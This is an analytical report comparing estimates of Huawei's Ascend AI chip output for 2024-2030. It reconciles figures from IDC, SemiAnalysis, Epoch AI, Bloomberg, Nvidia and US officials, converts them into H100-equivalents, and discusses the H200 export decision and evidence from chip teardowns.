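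Epoch AI's stockpile calculation uses packaging yield twice. Lowering the yield from 80% to 75% therefore cuts the number of 910Cs made from leftover stacks by 23%, but the number of other HBM chips by only 6%.

### Why similar estimates may not confirm each other

Agreement between models is weaker evidence when they use the same inputs. Grunewald's 60,000 wafers a month is also Patel and colleagues' figure for 2026. Epoch AI takes the 13 million foreign stacks and CXMT's HBM capacity from SemiAnalysis, and McGuire also uses SemiAnalysis figures. If SemiAnalysis has the size of the stockpile wrong, Patel and colleagues and Epoch AI are both wrong in the same direction, and comparing their results won't reveal the error.

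Figures can also change when other analysts repeat them. McGuire says that SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to complete only 200,000 to 300,000 chips in 2025 because of the HBM shortage. The SemiAnalysis article, by Patel and colleagues, gives 805,000 for 2025 and 250,000 to 300,000 for 2026. The discrepancy may be a mistake over the year rather than a disagreement between two separate estimates for 2025.

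Epoch AI notes that its total for 2026 closely matches a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascends. But half of Epoch AI's total is Huawei's own plan for the 950PR, so the comparison is partly between two Huawei targets. It tests the model only on the other 750,000 units, where an overestimate for one group of chips could offset an underestimate for another.

Estimates that use different methods provide a better check. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated China's AI computing power from the supply of chips, while a companion article estimated it from what Chinese companies would need to train and run their models. The two authors compared results only after they had finished, and both had arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk is confident in the number only to within an order of magnitude, so the close match must be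 partly luck. The figure also covers all of China's AI computing power, including foreign chips, so a large error in the estimate of Ascend output could go unnoticed.

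## How far apart published estimates have been

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, an under secretary at the US Commerce Department, told Congress that Huawei could make just 200,000 Ascend chips that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (2026) reported data from the market research firm IDC that put Huawei's 2025 shipments at about 812,000 AI chips. Most other estimates for the year fall between these two, and much of the spread comes from counting different things.

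IDC's total is the best benchmark for 2025 because IDC compiled it after the year ended and counted shipments instead of inferring them from parts. Shipments should be close to production when customers take everything a company makes. Huawei still lacked the production capacity to meet demand in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

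### Estimates for 2024 and 2025

Several of the figures for 2025 are Huawei's own plans, which unnamed sources described to journalists. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Set to Test New Ascend 910D AI Chip* (2025) cites an April 2025 *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei would deliver more than 800,000 910Bs and 910Cs that year. In September Bloomberg's sources gave a smaller figure that covered only 910Cs, with 200,000 for sale and about 100,000 for Huawei's cloud business and possibly some state-linked projects, according to the Bloomberg article carried by Gulf News as *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*.

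The investment bank Mizuho forecast that Huawei would ship 700,000 Ascend chips in 2025, according to TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025). Nvidia gave the US government a higher estimate in a report that The Wire China has reviewed. Nvidia took the report's numbers from SemiAnalysis, CSIS and banks including Bernstein and Morgan Stanley, and did no new modelling.

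| Year | Source | Published | Figure | What it counts | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 507,000 | Units shipped, with TSMC or SMIC dies | Supply-chain analysis |
| 2024 | Nvidia, via The Wire China | 2025 | 200,000–450,000 | AI chips sold | Outside research |
| 2025 | *Wall Street Journal*, via TrendForce | April 2025 | More than 800,000 | 910Bs and 910Cs delivered | Unnamed sources |
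| 2025 | Mizuho, via TechNode | May 2025 | 700,000 | Ascend 910-series units shipped | Bank forecast |
| 2025 | Commerce Department, via Bloomberg Law | June 2025 | 200,000 | Ascends Huawei can make, perhaps only in China | Not published |
| 2025 | Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 805,000 | Units shipped, including 653,000 910Cs | Supply-chain analysis |
| 2025 | Bloomberg, via Gulf News | September 2025 | About 300,000 | 910Cs only | Unnamed sources |
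| 2025 | Bloomberg, via Gulf News | September 2025 | Up to 1 million | Dies, including inventory | Unnamed sources |
| 2025 | Nvidia, via The Wire China | 2025 | 1 million | AI chips sold | Outside research |
| 2025 | Sources close to Huawei, via McGuire | December 2025 | 300,000–400,000 | AI chips, probably 910Cs | Unnamed sources |
| 2025 | McGuire | December 2025 | 400,000 or 800,000 | 910Cs | Two scenarios |
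| 2025 | IDC, via Khaleej Times | April 2026 | 812,000 | AI chips shipped | Market data |
| 2025 | Epoch AI | 2026 | 800,000 | Units produced | Retrospective estimate |

Bloomberg's count of a million dies helps explain the figures of 300,000 to 400,000. The 300,000 910Cs would use 600,000 dies, leaving enough for 400,000 single-die 910Bs. The same plan therefore allows for up to 700,000 units, which is Mizuho's forecast. The range that McGuire attributes to sources familiar with Huawei's plans probably also counts only 910Cs. McGuire calls the units AI chips, but uses the top of the range as the number of 910Cs in the median scenario.

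The Commerce figure may leave out chips with Taiwanese dies. In a letter, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) described the department's projection as the number of Ascends Huawei could "indigenously manufacture", and credited it to testimony by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg Law's account of Kessler's testimony doesn't include that qualification. If the department meant only chips with SMIC dies, its 200,000 is compatible with IDC's 812,000, because chips with TSMC dies could account for the difference.

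On that reading, however, the estimates disagree more about SMIC's output. Even if all 200,000 chips were 910Cs, they would contain only 400,000 dies. JP Morgan's estimate for Huawei in 2025 equals about 630,000 to 680,000 dies of the 910's size. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC's production to reach a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. This could mean 1.5 million dies, as McGuire reads it, or enough dies to make that many finished chips, which is about 2.5 million. Estimates of Chinese-made dies for 2025 therefore range from 400,000 to as many as 2.5 million. Shipment totals can't be used to choose between them, because Huawei had enough TSMC dies to make all the chips it shipped.

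Another apparent conflict comes from comparing capacity with shipments. Patel and colleagues' figure of 1,175,000 units for 2025 is what Huawei could have made with enough memory, not a forecast.

Estimates still disagree on the mix of chips. Patel and colleagues count 653,000 910Cs for 2025, more than twice as many as Bloomberg's sources. The 805,000 units in Patel and colleagues' total would contain about 1.46 million dies. If IDC's 812,000 units included only 300,000 910Cs and the rest were 910Bs, they would contain about 1.11 million. Patel and colleagues' estimate would then imply almost a third more dies than IDC's, even though the two unit totals are within 1% of each other.

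### Estimates for 2026 and 2027

Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators in the first half of 2026, 86% more than a year earlier, according to IDC figures published in October and reported in AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), an investment firm's summary of a Reuters report. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) gives the same market shares from the IDC data as AdValorem's summary.

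Most of the full-year forecasts are older. The plan for 750,000 950PRs became public in March, when RTHK (2026), a Hong Kong broadcaster, reported that mass production would start in April and full-scale shipments would follow in the second half of the year.

| Year | Source | Published | Figure | What it counts | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 250,000–300,000 | 910Cs possible with only Chinese HBM | Memory forecast |
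| 2026 | Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | More than 5 million | 910Cs possible with enough HBM for every die | Die capacity |
| 2026 | Bloomberg, via Gulf News | September 2025 | Up to 1.6 million | Dies, including inventory | Unnamed sources |
| 2026 | Bloomberg, via Gulf News | September 2025 | 700,000 | Units: 600,000 910Cs and 100,000 four-die chips | Unnamed sources |
| 2026 | Nvidia, via The Wire China | 2025 | More than 700,000 | 910Cs SMIC will have made by the end of the year | Outside research |
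| 2026 | Bloomberg, via the House China Select Committee | December 2025 | "A few million" | Production capacity for 910Cs | Not published |
| 2026 | McGuire | December 2025 | 1 million or 2 million | 910Cs and 950s in equal numbers | Two scenarios |
| 2026 | RTHK | March 2026 | 750,000 | 950PRs only | Unnamed insiders |
| 2026 | *Wall Street Journal*, via Epoch AI | By 2026 | 1.5 million | Units Huawei expects to ship | Company expectation |
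| 2026 | Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million | Units produced | Sum over memory sources |
| First half of 2026 | IDC, via AdValorem | October 2026 | 572,000 | Accelerators shipped | Market data |
| 2027 | Nvidia, via The Wire China | 2025 | Several million | 910Bs made by SMIC | Outside research |
| 2027 | McGuire | December 2025 | 2 million or 4 million | 950s | Two scenarios |

Bloomberg's 1.6 million is a number of dies, with 1.2 million for the 600,000 910Cs and 400,000 for the 100,000 four-die chips. But TrendForce, citing EE Times China, soon repeated the figure as *units*, writing that Huawei would lift its total Ascend capacity to 1.6 million. That is more than twice the 700,000 chips in the plan Bloomberg reported.

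Even the number of processor dies may be lower than 1.6 million. Bloomberg's sources said the four-die chip would follow the 910C in late 2026, which matches the Ascend 950DT. That chip reportedly has two processor dies and two more for input and output. If Bloomberg's sources counted all four, the plan was for 1.4 million processor dies.

Gulf News also notes that the projections include dies Huawei already had in inventory. If about 440,000 TSMC dies were left at the end of 2025, SMIC had to supply fewer than 1.2 million of the 1.6 million. The planned increase is therefore weaker evidence of progress at SMIC than Bloomberg's article suggests.

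The plan Bloomberg reported can be reconciled with the *Wall Street Journal*'s 1.5 million. The plan's 700,000 units cover only two types of chip and leave out the 950PR. Adding the 750,000 950PRs gives 1.45 million. The close match could be a coincidence, because Huawei may have changed its plans for the other chips in the meantime.

The first-half shipments suggest that Huawei could reach 1.5 million units in 2026, but only if it ships about 930,000 in the second half. IDC's figures imply that it shipped roughly 308,000 in the first half of 2025 and 504,000 in the second, an increase of 64%. The same increase in 2026 would bring the year's total to 1.51 million. If shipments instead grew by only 13%, as they did between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, the total would be about 1.22 million.

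IDC's forecast for the whole market implies a figure between the two. According to AdValorem, IDC expects total accelerator shipments in China to grow 19% in 2026, to nearly 4.8 million. Huawei would ship about 1.35 million of these if it kept its first-half share. A range of 1.2 million to 1.5 million therefore looks reasonable for Huawei in 2026. The 950PR's schedule points to the upper half of that range, but shortages of HBM and other parts could reduce the total.

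### Why the forecasts missed

The best early forecast for 2025 was the leaked plan that the *Wall Street Journal* reported in April, which was close to IDC's eventual count. Mizuho's forecast was 14% too low and Nvidia's was 23% too high. Patel and colleagues came within 1%, but they published in September, when two-thirds of the year had passed. Epoch AI's estimate of 800,000 adds little independent support because its model uses several inputs from SemiAnalysis.

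The Commerce figure was 75% too low as a forecast of Huawei's total output. If it covered only chips with Chinese dies, the mistake was using it as a total. If it covered all Ascends, the department badly underestimated how many chips Huawei could build from foreign parts. By then, Reuters had reported that TSMC had made nearly three million dies that probably went to Huawei.

McGuire missed for a different reason, apparently mistaking SemiAnalysis's 2026 forecast for its 2025 estimate. McGuire also describes 800,000 units in 2025 as "double the highest public estimates", although Patel and colleagues had published their figure of 805,000 three months earlier. As a result, the scenario that McGuire calls very aggressive was almost exactly right about the number of units, and the median scenario was only half of IDC's count. The mistake matters less for McGuire's argument than for the median,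 because McGuire concludes that Huawei trails Nvidia by a wide margin even in the high scenario.

For 2026, McGuire's two scenarios have been more accurate. The likely total of 1.2 million to 1.5 million lies between them, although the 950 will probably make up more than half of it.

Patel and colleagues made the largest underestimate for 2026, forecasting a fall to 250,000–300,000 chips. Huawei shipped about twice that many in the first six months. Patel and colleagues had assumed that Huawei would have only Chinese HBM, but foreign HBM stacks and the 950PR's slower memory kept output up.

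Patel and colleagues were right to be pessimistic about Chinese memory, since volume production had not begun by late November 2026. But total AI chip output is still likely to be at least four times their forecast.

The timing of the 950PR suggests that leftover foreign memory mattered a great deal. If its mass production began only in April, most of the 572,000 chips shipped in the first half were probably 910Cs and 910Bs. If 150,000 of the chips were 950PRs, the other 422,000 would nearly match Epoch AI's estimate of 430,000 910Cs for the whole year, and the 910C had sold out by August. Some of these chips may have been 910Bs, which need half as much memory, and Huawei may have finished others in late 2025. Even so, the shipments are hard to explain if the stockpile of foreign memory was empty by the end of 2025.

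Bloomberg's figure of 700,000 units will also prove too low as a total, mainly because it excludes the 950PR. First-half shipments weaken the low case based on JP Morgan's die forecast, which implied about 750,000 units in 2026. Huawei would have to ship fewer than 180,000 in the second half to end the year at that level. However, JP Morgan counts dies at the wafer stage, so chips shipped in early 2026 came largely from dies in its 2025 figures.

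It is too early to check the forecasts for 2027. Reaching McGuire's 2 million would require output to grow by roughly a third to two-thirds from the likely 2026 total, and reaching 4 million would require it to about triple. Nvidia's forecast of several million 910Bs looks unlikely, since Huawei has moved its production to the smaller dies of the 950 and plans to launch the 960 in 2027.

### Huawei's output and China's total

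Huawei made about half of the AI chips that Chinese companies shipped in 2025. The table shows IDC's breakdown as Khaleej Times reports it. The figures for Hygon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX are calculated from their percentage shares of Chinese companies' shipments, and the row for other Chinese companies is the remainder.

| Company | Accelerators shipped in China in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Huawei | 812,000 |
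| T-Head (Alibaba) | 265,000 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 116,000 |
| Cambricon | 116,000 |
| Hygon | about 83,000 |
| MetaX | about 66,000 |
| Iluvatar CoreX | about 50,000 |
| Other Chinese companies | about 140,000 |
| All Chinese companies | 1.65 million |
| Nvidia | 2.2 million |
| AMD | 160,000 |
| Whole market | about 4 million |

An estimate of "Chinese AI chips" can therefore be twice as large as an estimate of Huawei's Ascend chips, even if both include the same number of Ascends. IDC also categorizes chips by brand rather than place of manufacture.

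Totals of several million usually include foreign chips. Digital Citizen's *China’s Domestic Chip Shipments Could Reach 5 Million Units in 2026* says the domestic industry shipped about 4 million units in 2025 and could ship 5 million in 2026, and it puts the domestic manufacturing share at around 40%. Both the 4 million and the 40% match IDC's figures for the whole Chinese market, in which Nvidia accounts for 2.2 million. The article appears to have counted chips sold in China as chips made there, though it warns that its figures may refer to different categories.

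Market shares can also mislead, because Chinese companies could reach a very high share if Nvidia left the market, even if they made no more chips. Huawei's share rose from 20% in 2025 to 28% in the first half of 2026, but part of the increase came from a 44% fall in Nvidia's shipments. A forecast of market share, such as the one in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*, can be converted into output only if it also includes the size of the market.

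Statements by Nvidia and Huawei executives conflict with IDC's data on the Chinese market. The Wire China reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said the company's share in China has fallen to zero, but IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia accelerators there in the first half of 2026. Huang may have meant only the advanced chips that US controls cover. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reported in October that Huawei's Eric Xu says Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, but IDC had Nvidia ahead by about 106,000 units in the first half. Xu could be right about a later period, but Huawei acknowledges that Nvidia's sales in China are hard to measure.

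### The H200 decision

On 8 December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would let Nvidia sell China its H200, the most powerful AI chip the United States had ever approved for export there. Bloomberg reported the next day that the decision took account of estimates that Huawei's capacity to make 910Cs would rise to "a few million" in 2026. The House China Select Committee quoted that report in a letter to Lutnick. White House officials had also concluded that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system of 384 Ascend chips, performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72, which has 72 Blackwell chips.

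Six months earlier, Kessler had told Congress that Huawei could make 200,000 Ascends in 2025. That figure and "a few million" could both be correct only if Huawei's output rose more than tenfold in a year, or if one figure was for output and the other for capacity. "A few million" also doesn't match the plans described at the time. Bloomberg's sources had said that Huawei planned to make 600,000 Ascend 910C chips in 2026. The forecast in Nvidia's report was that production would reach 50,000 a month, or 600,000 a year.

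The closest published figures are upper limits. Patel and colleagues reached 5 million by assuming unlimited HBM, and CSIS reached 4.8 million by assuming that SMIC would use all its advanced wafers for Ascend. If officials took their estimate from calculations like these, they treated the number of chips SMIC's wafer capacity might allow as an indication of Huawei's sales. The likely total for all Ascends in 2026 is below 2 million, and less than half of those are 910Cs.

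Nvidia had used its report on Huawei to lobby for the decision. The Wire China says the report warned that Huawei's stockpile and SMIC's growing capacity gave it "the flexibility to satisfy global AI chip demand." The report cited Reuters reporting on two to three million TSMC-made "AI chips". These were dies, and each 910C uses two, so they were enough for at most 1 million to 1.5 million 910Cs. Lennart Heim, who has estimated the size of the stockpile, asked why Huawei would have gone to TSMC if it could make that many chips at home.

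Nvidia's figures also suggest faster growth than Patel and colleagues' do. Nvidia put Huawei's chip sales at 200,000 to 450,000 in 2024 and 1 million in 2025, which would mean sales at least doubled. Patel and colleagues' figures imply an increase of 59%. Nvidia took its numbers from other organisations, but it chose which ones to present.

John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee, objected to the decision. In the December letter, he pointed out that CloudMatrix needs more than five times as many chips as Nvidia's system and that the 910C's main components came from Taiwan and South Korea. He also asked Lutnick for a briefing by 15 January 2026 on the evidence behind the decision.

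Moolenaar had already suggested, in the August letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP, that the United States sell China only chips slightly better than the best China could make on a commercially relevant scale. Intelligence agencies would assess China's capability and capacity each year. Under such a rule, a higher estimate of Chinese output could directly allow Nvidia to sell China better chips.

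Low estimates tended to support the controls, while high ones tended to support selling American chips to China. Kessler's department administers the controls. McGuire helped design US chip controls as a national security official and argues for keeping them. Nvidia wanted access to the Chinese market. Huawei's leaked plans may have had a commercial purpose too, because customers who expect plenty of Ascend chips have less reason to wait for American ones. Banks such as Mizuho and Morgan Stanley sell advice to investors, while IDC and Epoch AI have no obvious stake in a high or low count.

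Patel and colleagues don't fit that pattern. They rejected the 200,000 figure as far too low, yet they also argued for stricter controls. They used their high count for 2025 to show how much Huawei had gained from foreign parts, and their low forecast for 2026 to show how much it would lose without them.

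## From chip counts to computing power

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei would make a quarter as many chips as Nvidia but provide less than 4% as much computing power, because the average Nvidia chip made that year would be more than six times as powerful as the average Huawei Ascend. Ascend chips also vary in power, so even an accurate count of them isn't enough to work out how much computing power Huawei's customers are getting.

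### The H100-equivalent

Analysts deal with this by converting every chip into H100-equivalents, amounts of computing power equal to the rated performance of one Nvidia H100, which began shipping in 2022:

H100-equivalents per chip = 8-bit throughput in TFLOPS ÷ 1,979

One TFLOPS is a trillion calculations a second, and 8-bit refers to the size of the numbers in those calculations. Smaller numbers are less precise but faster to process. The ratings are for "dense" calculations, so they exclude a shortcut for skipping zeros that can double a chip's advertised speed. The Ascend 910C has no built-in support for 8-bit floating-point numbers, so Epoch AI divides the chip's 16-bit throughput by the H100's, which is 989 TFLOPS.

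At about half an H100 for each 950 and 0.79 for each 910C, Epoch AI's product mix for 2026 adds up as follows.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | H100-equivalents each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 0.51 | 379,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 320,000 | 0.51 | 162,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 0.79 | 340,000 |
| All | 1.5 million | 0.59 | About 880,000 |

The conversion overstates the 910C's performance on newer models that use 8-bit floating-point numbers. The chip has to process those numbers in a 16-bit format, at roughly 780 TFLOPS compared with the H100's 1,979, so it counts as 0.39 of an H100. If all the chips did this kind of work, the year's total would fall to about 710,000 H100 equivalents.

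When production shifts to smaller chips, the number of units can grow faster than total computing power. Patel and colleagues' figure of 805,000 units for 2025 equals about 575,000 H100-equivalents, assuming all the chips other than 910Cs were 910Bs with half the 910C's computing power. Epoch AI's figures for 2026 are 86% higher in units but only 53% higher in computing power.

But the result depends on the mix of chips made in 2025. If Huawei made only 300,000 910Cs that year, as Bloomberg's sources said, and the rest of IDC's 812,000 units were 910Bs, the year's output was about 440,000 H100-equivalents, and computing power would double in 2026. Analysts using the same chip counts for both years could therefore have widely different estimates of how fast China's supply is growing.

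### Counting by memory bandwidth

The same conversion works for memory bandwidth. An H100 reads its memory at 3.35 TB/s, so a 950DT with 4 TB/s counts as 1.19 H100s by this measure.

| Chip | Bandwidth | H100s of bandwidth each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 1.6 TB/s | 0.48 | 358,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 4 TB/s | 1.19 | 382,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 3.2 TB/s | 0.96 | 411,000 |
| All | | 0.77 | About 1.15 million |

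Huawei's output looks about 30% larger this way, at 5% to 6% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI gives a much lower bandwidth figure for 2026, 0.3 million, because it counts only the 240,000 950DTs with Chinese-made HBM.

Computing throughput is the better measure for training models and reading prompts, while memory bandwidth is usually better for producing answers. The choice of measure can matter more than any error in the chip count. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, plans to run its models on at least 160,000 950DTs at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times. Those chips have the computing throughput of about 81,000 H100s but the memory bandwidth of 191,000.

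Bandwidth is also where Huawei came closest to Nvidia on price. Epoch AI assumed $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for an Nvidia B300, which gives the two chips the same bandwidth per dollar. But Huawei has since raised the 950DT's price by 60%. At the $37,255 that Reuters reported in September, the 950DT provides about half as much bandwidth per dollar as a B300 at Epoch AI's assumed price.

### What the ratings leave out

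Both measures describe what a chip can do in ideal conditions. According to McGuire, DeepSeek's researchers concluded that a 910C performs about 60% as well as an H100. The 910C's specifications imply 79%. Using the 60% figure for Epoch AI's 430,000 910Cs would lower their estimated computing power by about 80,000 H100-equivalents.

Software probably accounts for much of the shortfall. Huawei's programming tools, called CANN, are far less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Even on Nvidia's hardware, SemiAnalysis got nearly five times as many tokens per second from the same system by changing the program that served the model. Huawei could therefore speed up the chips it has already sold by improving its software, and Chinese AI companies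 that can't buy enough Nvidia chips have a strong reason to help.

Large models also need many chips working together, so the network between them matters. In Nvidia's 72-chip rack, every chip can send data at 900 GB/s at the same time. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 also lets all its chips communicate at full speed, about 400 GB/s each, but the 8,192-chip Atlas 950 doesn't. Huawei's figures imply that each Atlas 950 chip can send about 1 TB/s into the network, but data for a distant chip passes through several shared links, any of which may be congested. How much this slows a job depends on whether the software can keep most of the traffic between neighbouring chips.

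Bigger systems break down more often because they contain more switches and optical parts. Huawei needs bigger systems because its chips are weaker, so some of the computing power it adds by connecting more chips will be lost to breakdowns. Nobody has published enough data from working Atlas systems to say how much.

### The comparison with Nvidia

McGuire's forecasts use total processing performance, a measure in US export rules that multiplies throughput by the number of bits. It gives the same ratios between chips as the H100-equivalent, so the unit counts in McGuire's scenarios are easy to convert. McGuire assumes that Nvidia produces 4.5 million chips in 2025 and that production grows 50% in each of the next two years. Each new model is assumed to make up 20% of production in its first year and 80% in its second.

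| Year | Forecast | Huawei's output in H100-equivalents | Compared with Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Epoch AI, all sources of memory | 880,000 | Under 4% |
| 2026 | Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | 120,000 | About 0.5% |
| 2026 | McGuire, high scenario | 1.3 million | 4% |
| 2027 | McGuire, median scenario | 1 million | 1% |
| 2027 | McGuire, high scenario | 2 million | 2% |
| 2028 | Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | About 1 million | About 1% |
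| 2030 | Epoch AI, optimistic scenario | 12–18 million | 12–18% of Nvidia's output in 2028 |

Huawei's share falls in McGuire's scenarios even though its output grows, because Nvidia makes more chips each year and each one is much more powerful. McGuire adds that even if Huawei increased production a hundredfold by 2027, its output would still be less than half of Nvidia's. Starting from 800,000 chips, Huawei would make 80 million Ascend 950s, or about 40 million H100-equivalents, compared with roughly 100 million H100-equivalents for Nvidia.

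Huawei would therefore still be far behind Nvidia even if estimates of Chinese production were far too low. If Huawei's true output in 2026 were twice Epoch AI's figure, it would be under 8% of Nvidia's instead of under 4%. Estimates can also give the same ratio while disagreeing about Huawei's output. McGuire's high scenario and Epoch AI's estimate both put Huawei at about 4% of Nvidia's output in 2026, but McGuire has Huawei making nearly 50% more computing power. The percentages match only because McGuire also assumes a larger output for Nvidia.

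Errors in the chip count matter much more for questions about absolute supply. DeepSeek's 160,000 chips are half of all the 950DTs in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026. Of that total, 240,000 depend on Chinese HBM, which no Chinese company was making in volume in late November. Without them, Huawei would have only 80,000. If DeepSeek got all of those, it would still have only half its chips that year, and other buyers would get none.

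The same problem affects the debate over selling Nvidia's H200 to China. An H200 has the same computing power as an H100, and McGuire calculates that China could not make the equivalent of three million H200s in a year until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. The gap between McGuire's two scenarios for 2027, one million and two million H100-equivalents, could easily move that date by more than a year.

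### Forecasts for 2028 and 2030

Epoch AI's forecast for 2028 assumes that Huawei has no HBM except what CXMT and XMC make. It splits Nvidia's lead in computing power into the amount of usable HBM each company has and the computing power it gets from each gigabyte. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much HBM as Chinese factories supply to Huawei and gets 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte, for a total lead of nearly 200 times. By 2028 growth in Chinese production cuts the HBM gap to 11 times, but improvements in Nvidia's chips widen the gap in computing power per gigabyte to 9 times. Nvidia would still have about 100 times as much computing power as Huawei.

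The chips forecast for 2028 have the combined memory bandwidth of 2.8 million H100s, or 3.2% of the bandwidth of Nvidia's output. An Ascend 960 should have about the same computing power as an H100 and 2.9 times the bandwidth, so the computing power and bandwidth forecasts both correspond to a little under a million chips.

The estimate for Nvidia is also uncertain. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia's main chip in 2028, the Rubin Ultra, will have 256 GB of memory, but reports range from 192 GB to 1 TB. If Nvidia put twice as much memory in each chip, the same HBM supply would be enough for half as many chips, and Huawei's share would double to about 2%.

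Even with large-scale smuggling, Huawei's output would remain far below Nvidia's. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it got from Chinese factories, its output would reach about 11% of Nvidia's. The smuggled memory would cost over $40 billion at $15 per GB, and the Shenzhen broker's price per GB in November 2026 was many times higher.

The 2030 forecast of 12–18 million H100-equivalents is a rough calculation with generous assumptions. Epoch AI assumes that China can start 2 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of that year, although the highest estimate it cites is 1.4 million, and that 30% of them go to HBM. It also assumes that Huawei makes only the Ascend 980, for which no specifications exist, and that this chip is eight times as powerful as a 950. With 1.4 million wafers, the forecast would fall to about 8–13 million. If the 980 were also only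 four times as powerful as a 950, the forecast would fall to 4–6 million.

Processor dies could run short before memory does. SMIC's next process is only about 20% denser, so an eightfold gain would take perhaps 13 dies the size of the 950's in each chip. At the yields in the earlier worked examples, the 2030 scenario would need roughly 80,000 to 125,000 SMIC wafers a month for Ascend alone. Better designs and yields would reduce that number, but SMIC would still need to expand greatly, as would the memory makers.

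### What changed in September 2026

Both sets of forecasts predate Huawei's annual conference in September 2026, where the company brought the Ascend 960DT forward by nine months (Cooter, 2026, *Huawei aims to deliver faster AI chips, faster*).

The new date matters most for comparisons between individual chips. Epoch AI and McGuire both expected Nvidia's best chip to be about 17 times as powerful as Huawei's in 2027, when the 950 would still have been Huawei's best chip for most of the year. If the 960DT arrives on time with twice the 950's power, Nvidia's best chip will be closer to nine times as powerful as Huawei's. Huawei would also have a chip with better specifications than the H200 three quarters earlier than McGuire expected.

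Total output may not benefit, because the new chip needs so much memory. The 960DT will have 288 GB with a bandwidth of 9.6 TB/s, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). That is three times the memory of the smaller 950DT, but the 960DT has only twice the computing power. The Chinese HBM that could support 820,000 of those 950DTs in 2027 would be enough for only about 273,000 960DTs. Huawei would get a third less computing power and about a fifth less bandwidth from the same memory. It might still prefer the 960DT, since customers would need fewer for a given job and could connect them more easily.

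The 960PR, due two quarters after the 960DT, could raise the forecasts. If it uses ordinary memory, as the 950PR probably does, HBM won't limit its production. Making 750,000 of them in 2028 would add about 760,000 H100-equivalents to Epoch AI's forecast of one million, if SMIC could supply the dies.

*中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市 專家潑冷水* (三立新聞網, 2026) reports that Eric Xu said Huawei's supply shortage leaves little room for foreign sales in the near term. Huawei cut the size of its planned Ascend 960 system from 15,488 chips to 4,096, which experts quoted in the article blamed on limited production capacity and HBM. They may be right, but a smaller system doesn't necessarily mean fewer chips in total, because Huawei could sell more systems. The difficulty of networking 15,488 chips would be enough to explain the cut.

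### Stacking processor dies

Huawei's long-term plan for more powerful chips is LogicFolding, which divides a processor's circuits between two or more layers of silicon and bonds the layers face to face. Signals can then take a short vertical path instead of a long wire across the die. Huawei's goal for 2031 is for two layers made on a 5 nm-class process to have, together, as many transistors per square millimetre of chip area as a single layer made on a 1.4 nm process.

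The first results come from a 2026 phone processor in which Huawei folded only the most critical circuits. Huawei reports 54% more transistors in the same area, and either 41% less power or a 13% higher clock speed, depending on how the chip is run. An AI processor is much harder to stack because it is larger and produces hundreds of watts of heat, compared with perhaps 10 watts for a phone chip. The larger size also reduces yield. At the defect density in Epoch AI's example, about half of two-layer stacks of phone dies would work, but only about 1% of stacks of 800 mm² dies would. These figures assume that Huawei doesn't reject bad dies before bonding.

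Huawei doesn't plan a stacked Ascend until the 990 in 2030, so stacking shouldn't affect forecasts for earlier years. Nvidia expects to stack its own processor dies in 2028, on a much denser process. A two-layer processor uses about twice as much silicon as a single-layer one of the same size. If SMIC's wafer supply is the limit, stacking will therefore give Huawei fewer, more powerful chips but not much more total computing power.

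## Checks against teardowns, revenue and installed systems

Estimates built from wafers, yields and memory stacks are less accurate if any of those inputs is wrong. Finished chips leave evidence that doesn't depend on those inputs. Laboratories can open a chip and identify who made its parts, Huawei's sales generate revenue, and satellites can photograph the cooling equipment at data centres that use the chips.

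### Teardowns of the 910C

In a teardown, engineers open a chip's package and examine the dies under a microscope. They can usually identify the manufacturer of that one sample with near certainty from the circuit layout and the maker's markings. TechInsights (2025) announced in August that it had received a 910C and finished its first analyses.

Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported the results in October. TSMC had made the processor dies, and the memory was an older generation of HBM. The findings covered "multiple samples" and applied to "at least some" of Huawei's chips. The full article, which a forum user reposted as *华为昇腾910C芯片被曝使用台积电、三星和SK海力士的先进组件*, identifies the memory as HBM2E and the Samsung and SK Hynix parts as coming from two different samples, so TechInsights opened at least two chips.

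The teardown confirms that foreign dies and memory went into 910Cs that Huawei sold in 2025. The type of memory matches Epoch AI's belief that the stockpile was mostly HBM2E. It is unclear how Huawei got the memory. SK Hynix said it had ended all transactions with Huawei in 2020, so its stacks probably reached Huawei through another buyer.

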